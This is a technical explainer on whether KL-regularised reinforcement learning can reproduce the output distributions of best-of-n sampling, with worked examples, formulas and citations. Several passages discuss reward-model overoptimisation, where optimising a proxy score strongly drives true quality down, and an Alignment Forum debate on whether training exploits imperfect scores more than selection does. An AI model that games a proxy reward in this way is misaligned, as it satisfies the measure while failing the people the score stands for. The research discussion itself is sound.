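# Can KL-regularised reinforcement learning reach the output distributions that best-of-n sampling reaches?

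## Two ways to steer a language model with a score

Best-of-n sampling and KL-regularised reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways to steer a language model towards outputs that do well on some numerical score. In best-of-n sampling, the user draws n outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. RL trains the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, while a penalty, the "KL" in the name, keeps the trained model close to the original. Both methods produce a new probability distribution over outputs. The question is whether each method can produce the distributions that the other produces.

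### The model and the score

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over text, which means that, given a prompt, every possible response has some probability, usually a tiny one. "Output" here means a whole response.

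The base model, written π0 in formulas, is the model before steering. Many authors use the term only for a model that has just been pretrained on raw text. Here it includes any starting model, which in practice has usually already had some training on example answers. The *RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, shows how much difference the training stages after pretraining make. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped. The short answer also has some probability under the pretrained model, and steering increases that probability.

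The score, or reward (r), is a number attached to a prompt and an output. It can come from a program that runs tests on generated code, in which case it may be just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits the network to their choices. The usual assumption behind the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, write as

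P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

Such a score is an imperfect proxy for quality because annotators make mistakes, the comparisons are finite, and training the reward model adds noise. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For a language model, the score may agree well with quality on ordinary outputs but diverge from it when selection or training optimises the score strongly.

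Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, under both best-of-n and RL.

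### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent outputs from the base model for the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the base model, and a larger n means stronger steering.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, a good one with score 1 and a bad one with score 0, and the base model produces the good one 10% of the time. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. Two draws raise the chance of returning the good output from 10% to 19%, seven raise it to 52%, and 22 raise it to 90%.

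Filtering is closely related to best-of-n. The user sets a threshold and keeps only outputs whose score passes it, which amounts to conditioning the base model on a high score. The expected number of draws is one over the probability of passing, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) notes for a pass-or-fail score. In the example, that is ten draws on average. Unlike best-of-n, filtering guarantees that the final output passes the threshold, but the number of draws isn't fixed in advance.

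Neither procedure needs the model's weights or token probabilities, so a developer who can reach a model only through a company's interface can still use them. Both need a score that picks good outputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that, for problems with a correct answer, drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct, but this helps only if the selector is reliable enough to find it.

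### KL-regularised reinforcement learning

RL needs some way of saying how far the trained model has moved, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered model π and a base model π0 it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw an output from the steered model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is there than under the base model, and average over many such draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

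If steering raises the probability of the good output for the two-output prompt from 10% to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.368 nats.

KL-regularised RL looks for the model that maximises

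expected score − λ · KL(π‖π0),

where λ sets how much score one nat of drift must earn. (Many authors write β for it.) The table works this out for three versions of the two-output model.

| Share of good outputs | KL from base (nats) | Objective at λ = 0.5 | Objective at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

At λ = 0.5, moving to 90% is hardly worthwhile, and the exact optimum is 45%. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for drift is small, and the 90% model is the best of the three. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) states the same problem as maximising the expected score subject to a limit on KL divergence. λ is then set so that the optimum reaches this limit. Doubling every score has the same effect on the RL optimum as halving λ, but it doesn't affect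 best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Nobody can try out every distribution over text, so training approaches the maximum in small steps:

1. Copy the base model. The copy will change, and the original stays frozen as the reference.
2. Let the copy generate outputs to a batch of prompts, and score them.
3. For each output, add up its token log-probabilities under the copy, subtract the same sum under the frozen original, multiply by λ and take the result off the score.
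4. Adjust the weights so that outputs with an above-average penalised score become likelier and the others less likely. Go back to step 2.

The common algorithms differ mostly in the last two steps. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one update can move the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt. Some implementations add the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the score. After training, the user draws one output per prompt.

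How practitioners set the penalty has changed over time. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert recounts that the first RLHF work on language models, in 2019, fixed a target KL and used a controller to raise or lower λ to hit it. Later practice moved to a small constant. Several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 to K3, have no penalty towards a reference model. Lambert's own group tried a small penalty when training agents for terminal work. Collapses became less severe but the reward fell, and the final recipe set λ to zero. Without the penalty, the objective favours putting all probability on the top-scoring outputs. Theorems about the KL-regularised optimum therefore do not automatically cover these runs, although Lambert also notes that RL tends to stay fairly close to its starting model even without it.

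In the two-output example, the methods are easy to match because one number, the share of good outputs, describes the whole distribution. A λ of about 0.44 gives the same 52% as seven draws. A real model has an enormous number of outputs with many different scores, but there is still only one λ to adjust. It is far from obvious that any value of λ reproduces the whole distribution that a given n produces.

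### What depends on the choice

One difference between the two methods is cost. Best-of-100 requires about a hundred generations and a hundred scorings for every question. RL is expensive to train, but the trained model may then need only one generation per question. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as a way of moving the work of search into the weights. The drawback they point out is that changing the score means training the model again, which best-of-n doesn't require.

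Researchers disagree about the other part, which is what happens when the score is imperfect. Some hold that training and selection fail differently, because training can strengthen whatever raises the score, whether or not the output keeps the qualities that usually went with a high score, whereas selection can only pick among outputs the base model would have written anyway. The blog post *Take 13* makes a similar argument about models trained to continue text that carries a high rating, which is not quite best-of-n. It argues that asking for a rating people regularly achieve exploits the raters less than searching for the maximum.

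Early measurements give this limited support. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, but that the relation between proxy score and gold score looked similar for the two methods. They set the explicit KL penalty to zero in nearly all of their RL experiments, so the comparison provides little evidence about KL-regularised RL.

If the ideal result of KL-regularised RL were the same distribution that best-of-n produces, any difference in how the two methods fail would have to come from the limits of the model or from the training process. If the two distributions differ, the objective may be part of the cause.

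The dispute developed in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, posted to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 14 December 2022. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued that filtering was the safer method, and Shlegeris doubted it. Sam Marks, Paul Christiano, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner debated the question using toy examples and the mathematics of the KL penalty.

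### Four senses of "reach"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reach", which can mean four things. The answer is not the same for all of them.

- Ideal optimum: would the best-of-n distribution maximise the penalised objective if every distribution were available? Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved that, in the simplest one-step case, the match is exact only when the scores follow one particular distribution. For long outputs they proved that the gap per token shrinks to zero, given certain assumptions about the model and the score.
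- Representable: does any setting of the model's weights make a single sample follow that distribution? Christiano's term for a bound of this kind was a capability limit, and no amount of training gets past it.
- Found by training: does RL, started from the base model, actually arrive there? On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-n close to the highest score possible for a given KL divergence, and PPO and GRPO well below it.
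- Affordable: can anyone pay for it? Here the shortfall is on the side of sampling. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, and Chan remarked under Shlegeris's post that RL regularly finds text 30 or more nats away from the base model, where best-of-n would need about e³⁰ draws, or ten trillion.

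## The output distribution each method aims at

We assume for now that the model can represent any distribution over outputs and that training can reach it. Each method then aims at a single distribution for each prompt, given by a short formula. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that both formulas multiply an output's base probability by a weight that never falls as the score rises. The methods differ in how they compute the weight.

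### The winner of n draws

The weight for best-of-n depends on the score rank F of an output, which is the share of base-model outputs to the same prompt that score no higher. Assume first that ties never happen and that every single output has a negligible probability. A draw with score rank F wins if the other n − 1 draws all score below it. Each of them does so with probability F, so the chance is Fⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws can be the winner, which brings in a factor of n, and the density of the best-of-n distribution is

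n · Fⁿ⁻¹ · π0.

With n = 4, an output at the base model's median (F = 0.5) becomes half as likely, and an output at the very top becomes four times as likely. The probability doesn't change at F = 0.63, so roughly the top 37% of outputs become more likely and the rest become less likely.

The win rate is the probability that a steered output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model. For best-of-n sampling, the n samples and the fresh draw all come from the base model, so each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest. The fresh draw scores highest with probability 1/(n+1), and otherwise the best of the n samples beats it. The win rate is therefore n/(n+1).

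The KL divergence from the base model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the weight, which is ln n + (n − 1) · ln F. A winner's score rank lies below u with probability uⁿ, and under that distribution ln F averages −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate against the base model | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
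| 100 | 99% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

These figures don't depend on the prompt or on the scores.

### Corrections for discrete outputs

Text is discrete, and the same output can come up more than once in n draws. Write F₋ for the share of base-model outputs that score strictly lower than a given output. If all scores are distinct, that output wins when none of the n draws scores higher and at least one of them is the output itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the resulting probability:

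Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ.

They also show that the KL formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs with scores 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the output scored 0 with probability 1/2ⁿ, so as n grows it almost always returns the other, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

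The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. To see why, we can place the outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, giving each an interval as wide as its base probability. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n points uniformly at random from the line and keeping the rightmost. The formula gives the KL divergence of that point's position from the uniform distribution. But the user sees only which interval the point landed in, and discarding the exact position can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

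Beirami and colleagues bound the formula's error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. For a response of several paragraphs that probability is tiny, so Gui and colleagues treat the formula as nearly exact. For short answers it can be quite inaccurate. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was loose by around 20 draws. Gao and colleagues used it in their overoptimisation measurements, so their plots may overstate how far best-of-n drifted, though not by much if the responses were long. The win rate of n/(n+1) also becomes an upper bound, because the winner can tie with its opponent. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate in the two-output example cannot exceed 75%.

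Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, whether outputs are discrete or continuous. To return a given output, best-of-n must draw it at least once, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, obtains the same bound by splitting the weight into two factors, Fⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds 1, and a sum that lies between 1 and n. The bound holds for any score, so even a score that is badly wrong about a rare output can't make that output more than n times as likely. There is no comparable limit on how much less likely an output can become. Best-of-n returns the lowest-scoring output only if all n draws produce it, so at n = 4 a base probability of 1% falls to one in 100 million.

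### The exponential tilt

Written out over all outputs, the objective of KL-regularised RL is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − λ · ln( π(y)/π0(y) ) ].

The expression in brackets is the penalised score from the training loop described earlier. If two outputs had different penalised scores, shifting a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the objective. At the maximum, then, all outputs must have the same penalised score. Solving for π(y), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

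π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

KL-regularised reinforcement learning aims at the exponential tilt. When training reaches this distribution, no output has an above-average penalised score, so the updates have nothing left to reinforce.

A second derivation shows how much every other distribution loses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as

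λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So if Z is finite, which an upper limit on the scores guarantees, the tilt is the unique maximiser. Any other distribution scores lower on the objective by exactly λ times its KL divergence from the tilt. Maximising the objective therefore amounts to matching a fixed target distribution, and if training can choose only from a restricted set of models, the best is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*.

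When λ is very large, the target is almost the base model. As λ shrinks, the target concentrates on the top-scoring outputs. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities at every λ, because their exponential factors cancel. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with a training method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. At its optimum, that method can favour the more common of two equally correct answers more strongly than the base model does. Best-of-n also preserves the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores if the user breaks ties at random.

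### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the tilt as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r/λ) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the tilt is the posterior.

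The tilt is the base model conditioned on an imaginary judge accepting its output. The judge accepts each output with probability exp(r/λ), where r is the output's score minus the highest possible score. Subtracting that constant leaves the tilt unchanged. At λ = 1 the judge accepts an output one point below the highest possible score 37% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 about once in 22,000 times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same dependence, with a strong penalty corresponding to a modest update on the evidence and a weak one to treating the evidence as almost certain.

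If the score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, then at λ = 1 the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of one output against another by the odds that an annotator prefers the first. For example, if the first output scores one point higher, annotators prefer it in 73% of comparisons, so the tilt multiplies its odds by 2.7.

The identity is beyond dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which uses it to simulate RL for agents whose weights are inaccessible, notes that the same proof justifies variational inference, the standard way to fit a simple distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute. How much the Bayesian vocabulary adds is more debatable. Korbak and colleagues value it because it separates the choice of a target from the method of approximating it. RL fits a model to the target, whereas rejecting and redrawing samples produces outputs from a target without any training.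 A disappointing result can therefore come from a bad target or a bad approximation, and a comparison of RL with best-of-n has to distinguish between them.

They also use the reading to defend the KL penalty. They argue that a model that produces only top-scoring outputs would be undesirable even if the score were perfect. They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may want just the single best output, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often a poor one. This is a reasonable case for keeping some spread, but it gives no reason to prefer the exponential form over others. The "evidence" is also only a number from a reward model, not something anyone has observed.

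They also mentioned that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, which their account did not explain. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, have since derived such a law from an expansion for weak tilts. Applied to the score itself, the expansion gives a rise in the mean of about √(2 · KL) times the standard deviation of the base model's scores. It covers only small drifts, so it may not be the whole explanation.

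### Filtering at a threshold

If a share w of base outputs passes the threshold, filtering makes each passing output 1/w times as likely and rules out the rest. Beirami and colleagues derive a KL divergence of ln(1/w) from the base distribution and a win rate of 1 − w/2 against it.

Filtering and best-of-n therefore have different win rates at the same KL divergence. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at 0.64 nats, while a filter with the same KL divergence passes the top 53% of outputs and wins only 74% of the time. But a filter that passes the top quarter of outputs needs four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of the time, at 1.39 nats. Best-of-n can be seen as filtering with a threshold that varies from one use to the next. The threshold is the runner-up's score, and the winner is a random draw from the base-model outputs that score higher.

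The tilt never imposes a hard cut-off. If the score is pass-or-fail and the base model passes 10% of the time, the tilt passes 94% of the time at λ = 0.2 and 99.96% at λ = 0.1, but every failing output keeps some probability. Dymetman proves that the tilt approaches the filtered distribution as λ goes to zero, and that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that always pass. The KL divergence of the tilt from the filtered distribution is still infinite at every positive λ, because the filtered distribution gives failing outputs zero probability. For the same reason, an RL objective of this kind can't directly target the filtered distribution.

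### Four scores worked through

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the base model produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

For best-of-4, the score ranks are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their fourth powers are 0.0256, 0.2401, 0.6561 and 1, and subtracting the previous power from each gives the four probabilities. The tilt with λ = 1 multiplies the base probabilities by 1, e, e² and e³, which gives 0.400, 0.815, 1.478 and 2.009. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 4.702, gives the distribution. The last column of the table adds a filter that accepts scores of 2 and above.

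| | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilt, λ = 1 | Filter at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0.400 | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Score 1 | 0.300 | 0.215 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Score 2 | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.314 | 0.667 |
| Score 3 | 0.100 | 0.344 | 0.427 | 0.333 |
| Mean score | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| Win rate | 50% | 78% | 77% | 85% |

Best-of-4 and the tilt have almost the same mean score, but best-of-4 most often returns the output with score 2, while the tilt most often returns the one with score 3. The tilt also returns the worst output more than three times as often as best-of-4 does. Here, someone who mainly wants to avoid bad outputs would prefer best-of-4, while someone who wants as many top outputs as possible would prefer the tilt.

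Changing λ would not remove the difference, because for any λ the tilt multiplies an output's weight by the same factor for each extra point of score. That factor is e at λ = 1. With best-of-4, the factor shrinks as the score rises, from 11 between scores 0 and 1 to 2.9 and then 1.7 for the next two points. The tilt also makes the top output 4.27 times likelier than the base model does, while best-of-4 can make an output at most 4 times likelier.

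These numbers are consistent with Dymetman's identity. At λ = 1, the RL objective is 1.00 for the base model, 1.49 for best-of-4 and 1.55 for the tilt. Best-of-4 falls short of the tilt by 0.057, which is its KL divergence from the tilt. It achieves about 90% of the possible improvement in the objective, even though it puts a fifth less probability on the best output than the tilt does.

Beirami and colleagues found something similar with three possible outputs of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. They used the win rate as the score for the tilt and traced the distributions each method produces as its setting varies. The distributions could be very different, but best-of-n and the tilt had strikingly similar win rates at a given KL divergence. Plots of win rate against KL divergence, the usual way to compare steering methods, can therefore hide differences in the outputs users receive.

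### Order and size of the scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the tilt uses their size. In the example, the tilt gives the top output a probability of 43%. This rises to 99.9% if the top score is raised from 3 to 10, and falls to 23% if the top score is lowered to 2.1. The best-of-4 distribution is the same in all three cases and gives the top output 34%. Choi and colleagues also describe best-of-n as a tilt, but with ln F in place of the score.

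Whether a method should use the size of a score, rather than only its rank, depends on where the score comes from. Gui and colleagues argue that preference judgements determine a reward only up to transformations that preserve order. If so, the gap between scores of 2 and 3 is partly an artefact. The gaps do have a meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, but only if the model describes the annotators correctly. When the score is a real quantity, such as the number of tests a program passes, best-of-n loses information by using only the order.

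The two methods also spread steering differently across prompts. For long outputs, best-of-n moves the distribution by about the same number of nats on every prompt. The tilt moves it further where the scores are more spread out, and for weak steering the drift grows with the square of the spread. On a second prompt with the same base probabilities but scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, best-of-4 again drifts by 0.59 nats, while the tilt at λ = 1 drifts by 0.14 nats, about a quarter of its drift on the first prompt. A developer who sets one λ for all prompts therefore steers most on prompts where the reward model's scores differ widely between outputs, and very little where the scores are close.

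## When the two aims are the same distribution

### A free choice of reward

If the developer can choose any reward, KL-regularised RL can target almost any distribution. For a target q that gives some probability to every output the base model can produce, the developer can set the reward to λ · ln(q/π0). The exponential factor in the tilt is then q/π0, and multiplying π0 by it gives q.

For best-of-n, q/π0 is n · Fⁿ⁻¹, so the reward becomes

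λ(n − 1) · ln F + λ · ln n.

The second term is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect the optimum. Setting λ = 1/(n − 1) leaves only ln F, the logarithm of the score rank. Sessa and colleagues derived this version and added a correction for discrete outputs, which lies between 0 and ln n/(n − 1). In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, replacing the scores with rewards of 0, 2.41, 3.48 and 3.98 makes the tilt at λ = 1 exactly the best-of-4 distribution.

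This reward rises steeply among the worst outputs and levels off towards the best. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the very best output. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the reward encourages a model to avoid bad outputs more than to find outstanding ones, and they conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit than a raw score. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar objective with ordinary KL-regularised RL. The two objectives have the same optimum at the extremes, either the base model or only the top-scoring output, but generally have different optima in between.

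A developer who wants to train on ln F has to estimate it, because nobody knows how a response ranks among all the responses the base model might give. In their summarisation experiments, Sessa and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from the base model and counted how many scored no higher than the response being rated. Under Buck Shlegeris's post, Dalrymple objected that the Bayesian reading of RL requires an explicit transformation of the reward before training, which seemed computationally difficult. Chan replied that ordinary training on the score minus the KL penalty already approximates the update. Chan was right about the tilt, but a transformation is necessary when the target is the best-of-n distribution, and sampling makes a rough version of it feasible.

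Being able to choose any score doesn't give best-of-n the same freedom. If there are no ties, the score only determines how outputs are ranked, so best-of-100 always takes 63% of its outputs from the top-scoring 1% of the base distribution and almost none from the bottom half. Best-of-n can't match a filter that passes exactly half of the base model's outputs, whatever the n or the score, because it always leaves the failing outputs some probability.

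### The one score distribution that gives an exact match

The question is harder when both methods must use the same score. The best-of-n weight is a power of F, while the tilt's weight is exponential in r, so they agree only if ln F rises in a straight line with r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous scores, this happens with exactly one family of distributions. There must be a highest possible score b, and the distance below it must follow an exponential distribution:

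F = exp((r − b)/s) for scores up to b,

where s is the average distance from the top. The matching penalty weight is λ = s/(n − 1). If outputs fall short of the highest score by one point on average, best-of-5 is the tilt at λ = 0.25 and best-of-101 is the tilt at λ = 0.01. Scores of this kind bunch near the maximum and have a long tail of low values, as they might on an easy task where most answers are nearly perfect and a few contain serious mistakes.

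Real outputs are discrete, but best-of-n and the tilt still nearly match if there are enough possible outputs. For d equally likely outputs whose scores follow the same pattern, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.00002 nats.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) reports a numerical check that seems to show much more general agreement, but the result may depend on how the scores were generated. The check used random base distributions and random scores. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 outputs, and it stayed below 0.5 when there were fewer than 10. The scores were logarithms of probabilities, and if those probabilities were drawn uniformly and then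 rescaled, a small gap is expected, because the logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the distribution that makes the two methods coincide. In that case the check is little evidence of agreement for scores with other distributions.

### Mean score at equal KL divergence

When the two distributions differ, the tilt has the higher mean score at the same KL divergence from the base model. The size of the difference follows from Dymetman's identity. At equal KL divergence the penalties cancel, which leaves

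shortfall in mean score = λ · KL(π‖π\*).

Yang and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind and draw the converse conclusion that a method that almost matches the tilt's mean score, without exceeding its KL divergence, must produce almost the same distribution. The smaller λ is, the more the distributions can differ for a given gap in score.

Suppose the base model's scores r follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/λ) raises its mean by 1/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is then 1/(2λ²), so the gain in mean score is √(2 · KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that no policy can gain more than this when scores are Gaussian. The gain is at most KL/t + t/2 for any positive t, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives √(2 · KL).

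Gaussian scores have no upper limit, but Z is still finite at every λ, so the tilt exists. With heavier tails it may not.

The table compares best-of-n with the tilt that has the same KL divergence. Gains and spreads are in standard deviations of the base model's scores, and the tilt's spread is 1 in every row.

| n | KL from base (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, tilt | Spread, best-of-n | KL of best-of-n from tilt |
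|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Best-of-100 achieves 93% of the tilt's gain, but its outputs are much more uniform in quality. About 15% of the tilt's outputs fall outside the base model's top 5%, compared with 0.6% for best-of-100. The tilt also produces more exceptionally good outputs. 9.5% of its outputs are more than four standard deviations above the base model's mean, compared with 0.3% for best-of-100 and about 1 in 32,000 for the base model.

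The shortfall can be larger when there are only a few outputs and one scores far above the rest, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and ignores the gaps between them. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, plot a case with three outputs, which have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.82. The mean score under best-of-n stays clearly below the highest possible at the same KL divergence until n reaches about 50. At n = 10, best-of-n returns the middle output 54% of the time and the top output 40% of the time, for a mean score of 0.42. The tilt with the same KL divergence returns the top output 62% of the time, for a mean of 0.53.

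### Win rate at equal KL divergence

Best-of-n has the higher win rate. In the Gaussian example, best-of-100 beats a fresh draw from the base model 99.0% of the time, compared with 97.1% for the tilt with the same KL divergence.

The best possible win rate comes from another KL-regularised problem. A steered output with score rank F beats a fresh draw with probability F, so the win rate is just the average score rank. Maximising it for a given KL divergence is therefore ordinary KL-regularised RL with F as the reward, and Gui and colleagues prove that the optimum is proportional to

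π0 · exp(cF),

where the constant c sets the KL divergence. Its win rate is 1/(1 − e⁻ᶜ) − 1/c. At the KL divergence of best-of-2 this comes to 67.6%, against 66.7% for best-of-2 itself. For n = 4 the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and for n = 100 they differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal in this sense, with a gap that is largest at n = 2 and always below one percentage point.

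The two formulas are so close because ln F is nearly equal to F − 1 when F is near 1. The best-of-n weight is then approximately n · exp((n − 1)(F − 1)), an exponential tilt of the score rank. For large n, almost all winners have F close enough to 1 for the approximation to be good. At small n, the distributions differ for low-scoring outputs. For n = 4, an output at the 10th percentile keeps about 6% of its base probability under the optimal policy, but only 0.4% under best-of-n.

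When the reward is the score rank, the best-of-n distribution is very nearly the one KL-regularised RL aims at. Gui and colleagues also used this result to train models that imitate best-of-n. They prefer win rate to mean score because preference data record only which of two outputs is better. But win rate does not measure the margin of a win, and win rates against the base model soon become almost equal as policies improve. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 win 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, although in the Gaussian example their mean scores are 0.73 standard deviations apart.

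### Long outputs

Yang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approaches the tilt of the raw score as responses get longer. Every token must be an independent draw from the same distribution, and a response's score must be the sum of its tokens' scores. The number of draws must grow exponentially with response length m, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt, divided by m, then goes to zero as m grows.

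In a long response of m tokens from the base model, the token frequencies are usually close to p. The probability that they resemble another distribution v is roughly exp(−m · KL(v‖p)). Among exp(mδ) draws, frequencies less than δ nats from p will almost certainly turn up, while those further away almost certainly won't. The highest-scoring draw therefore has roughly the highest-scoring frequencies within δ nats of p. The tilt also has these frequencies, because it maximises the mean score for a given KL divergence.

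The two distributions are still not identical. Under these assumptions, the tilt keeps the tokens independent, but best-of-n doesn't. In an example with two-token responses, Yang and colleagues calculate that best-of-2 produces the highest-scoring token 33.4% of the time at each position. If the positions were independent, both would have that token 11.2% of the time, but they actually do 7.8% of the time.

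The theorem also bounds the gap per token, not the total gap, which can grow. In the Gaussian example, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt rises from 0.49 nats at n = 100 to about 1.0 nats at n = 1,000,000. Over the same range, the KL divergence from the base model rises from 3.6 to 12.8 nats, so the gap shrinks only as a share of the total drift. If n stays fixed while responses get longer, the theorem adds little, because the drift per token goes to zero anyway. For a 500-token response, n = 148 corresponds to δ = 0.01 nats per token. Reaching 0.1 nats per token would take e⁵⁰ draws, which is infeasible.

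Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for real language models, whose tokens depend on earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the independence assumption in 2026. They let each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and they require the score to be a sum of terms that each depend only on a short stretch of text. The gap per token still goes to zero, so dependence between tokens is not an obstacle in itself. The condition on the score remains restrictive. A penalty for repeated words satisfies it, but a judgement on whether a proof is correct generally doesn't, since one wrong step can invalidate everything else.

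### Soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues propose soft best-of-n, which makes a small change to the selection step. The user draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). If λ is fixed and n increases, the distribution converges to the tilt at that λ, for any score on a finite set of outputs. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ goes to zero. When λ is very large, all n draws are about equally likely to be picked, which gives back the base model.

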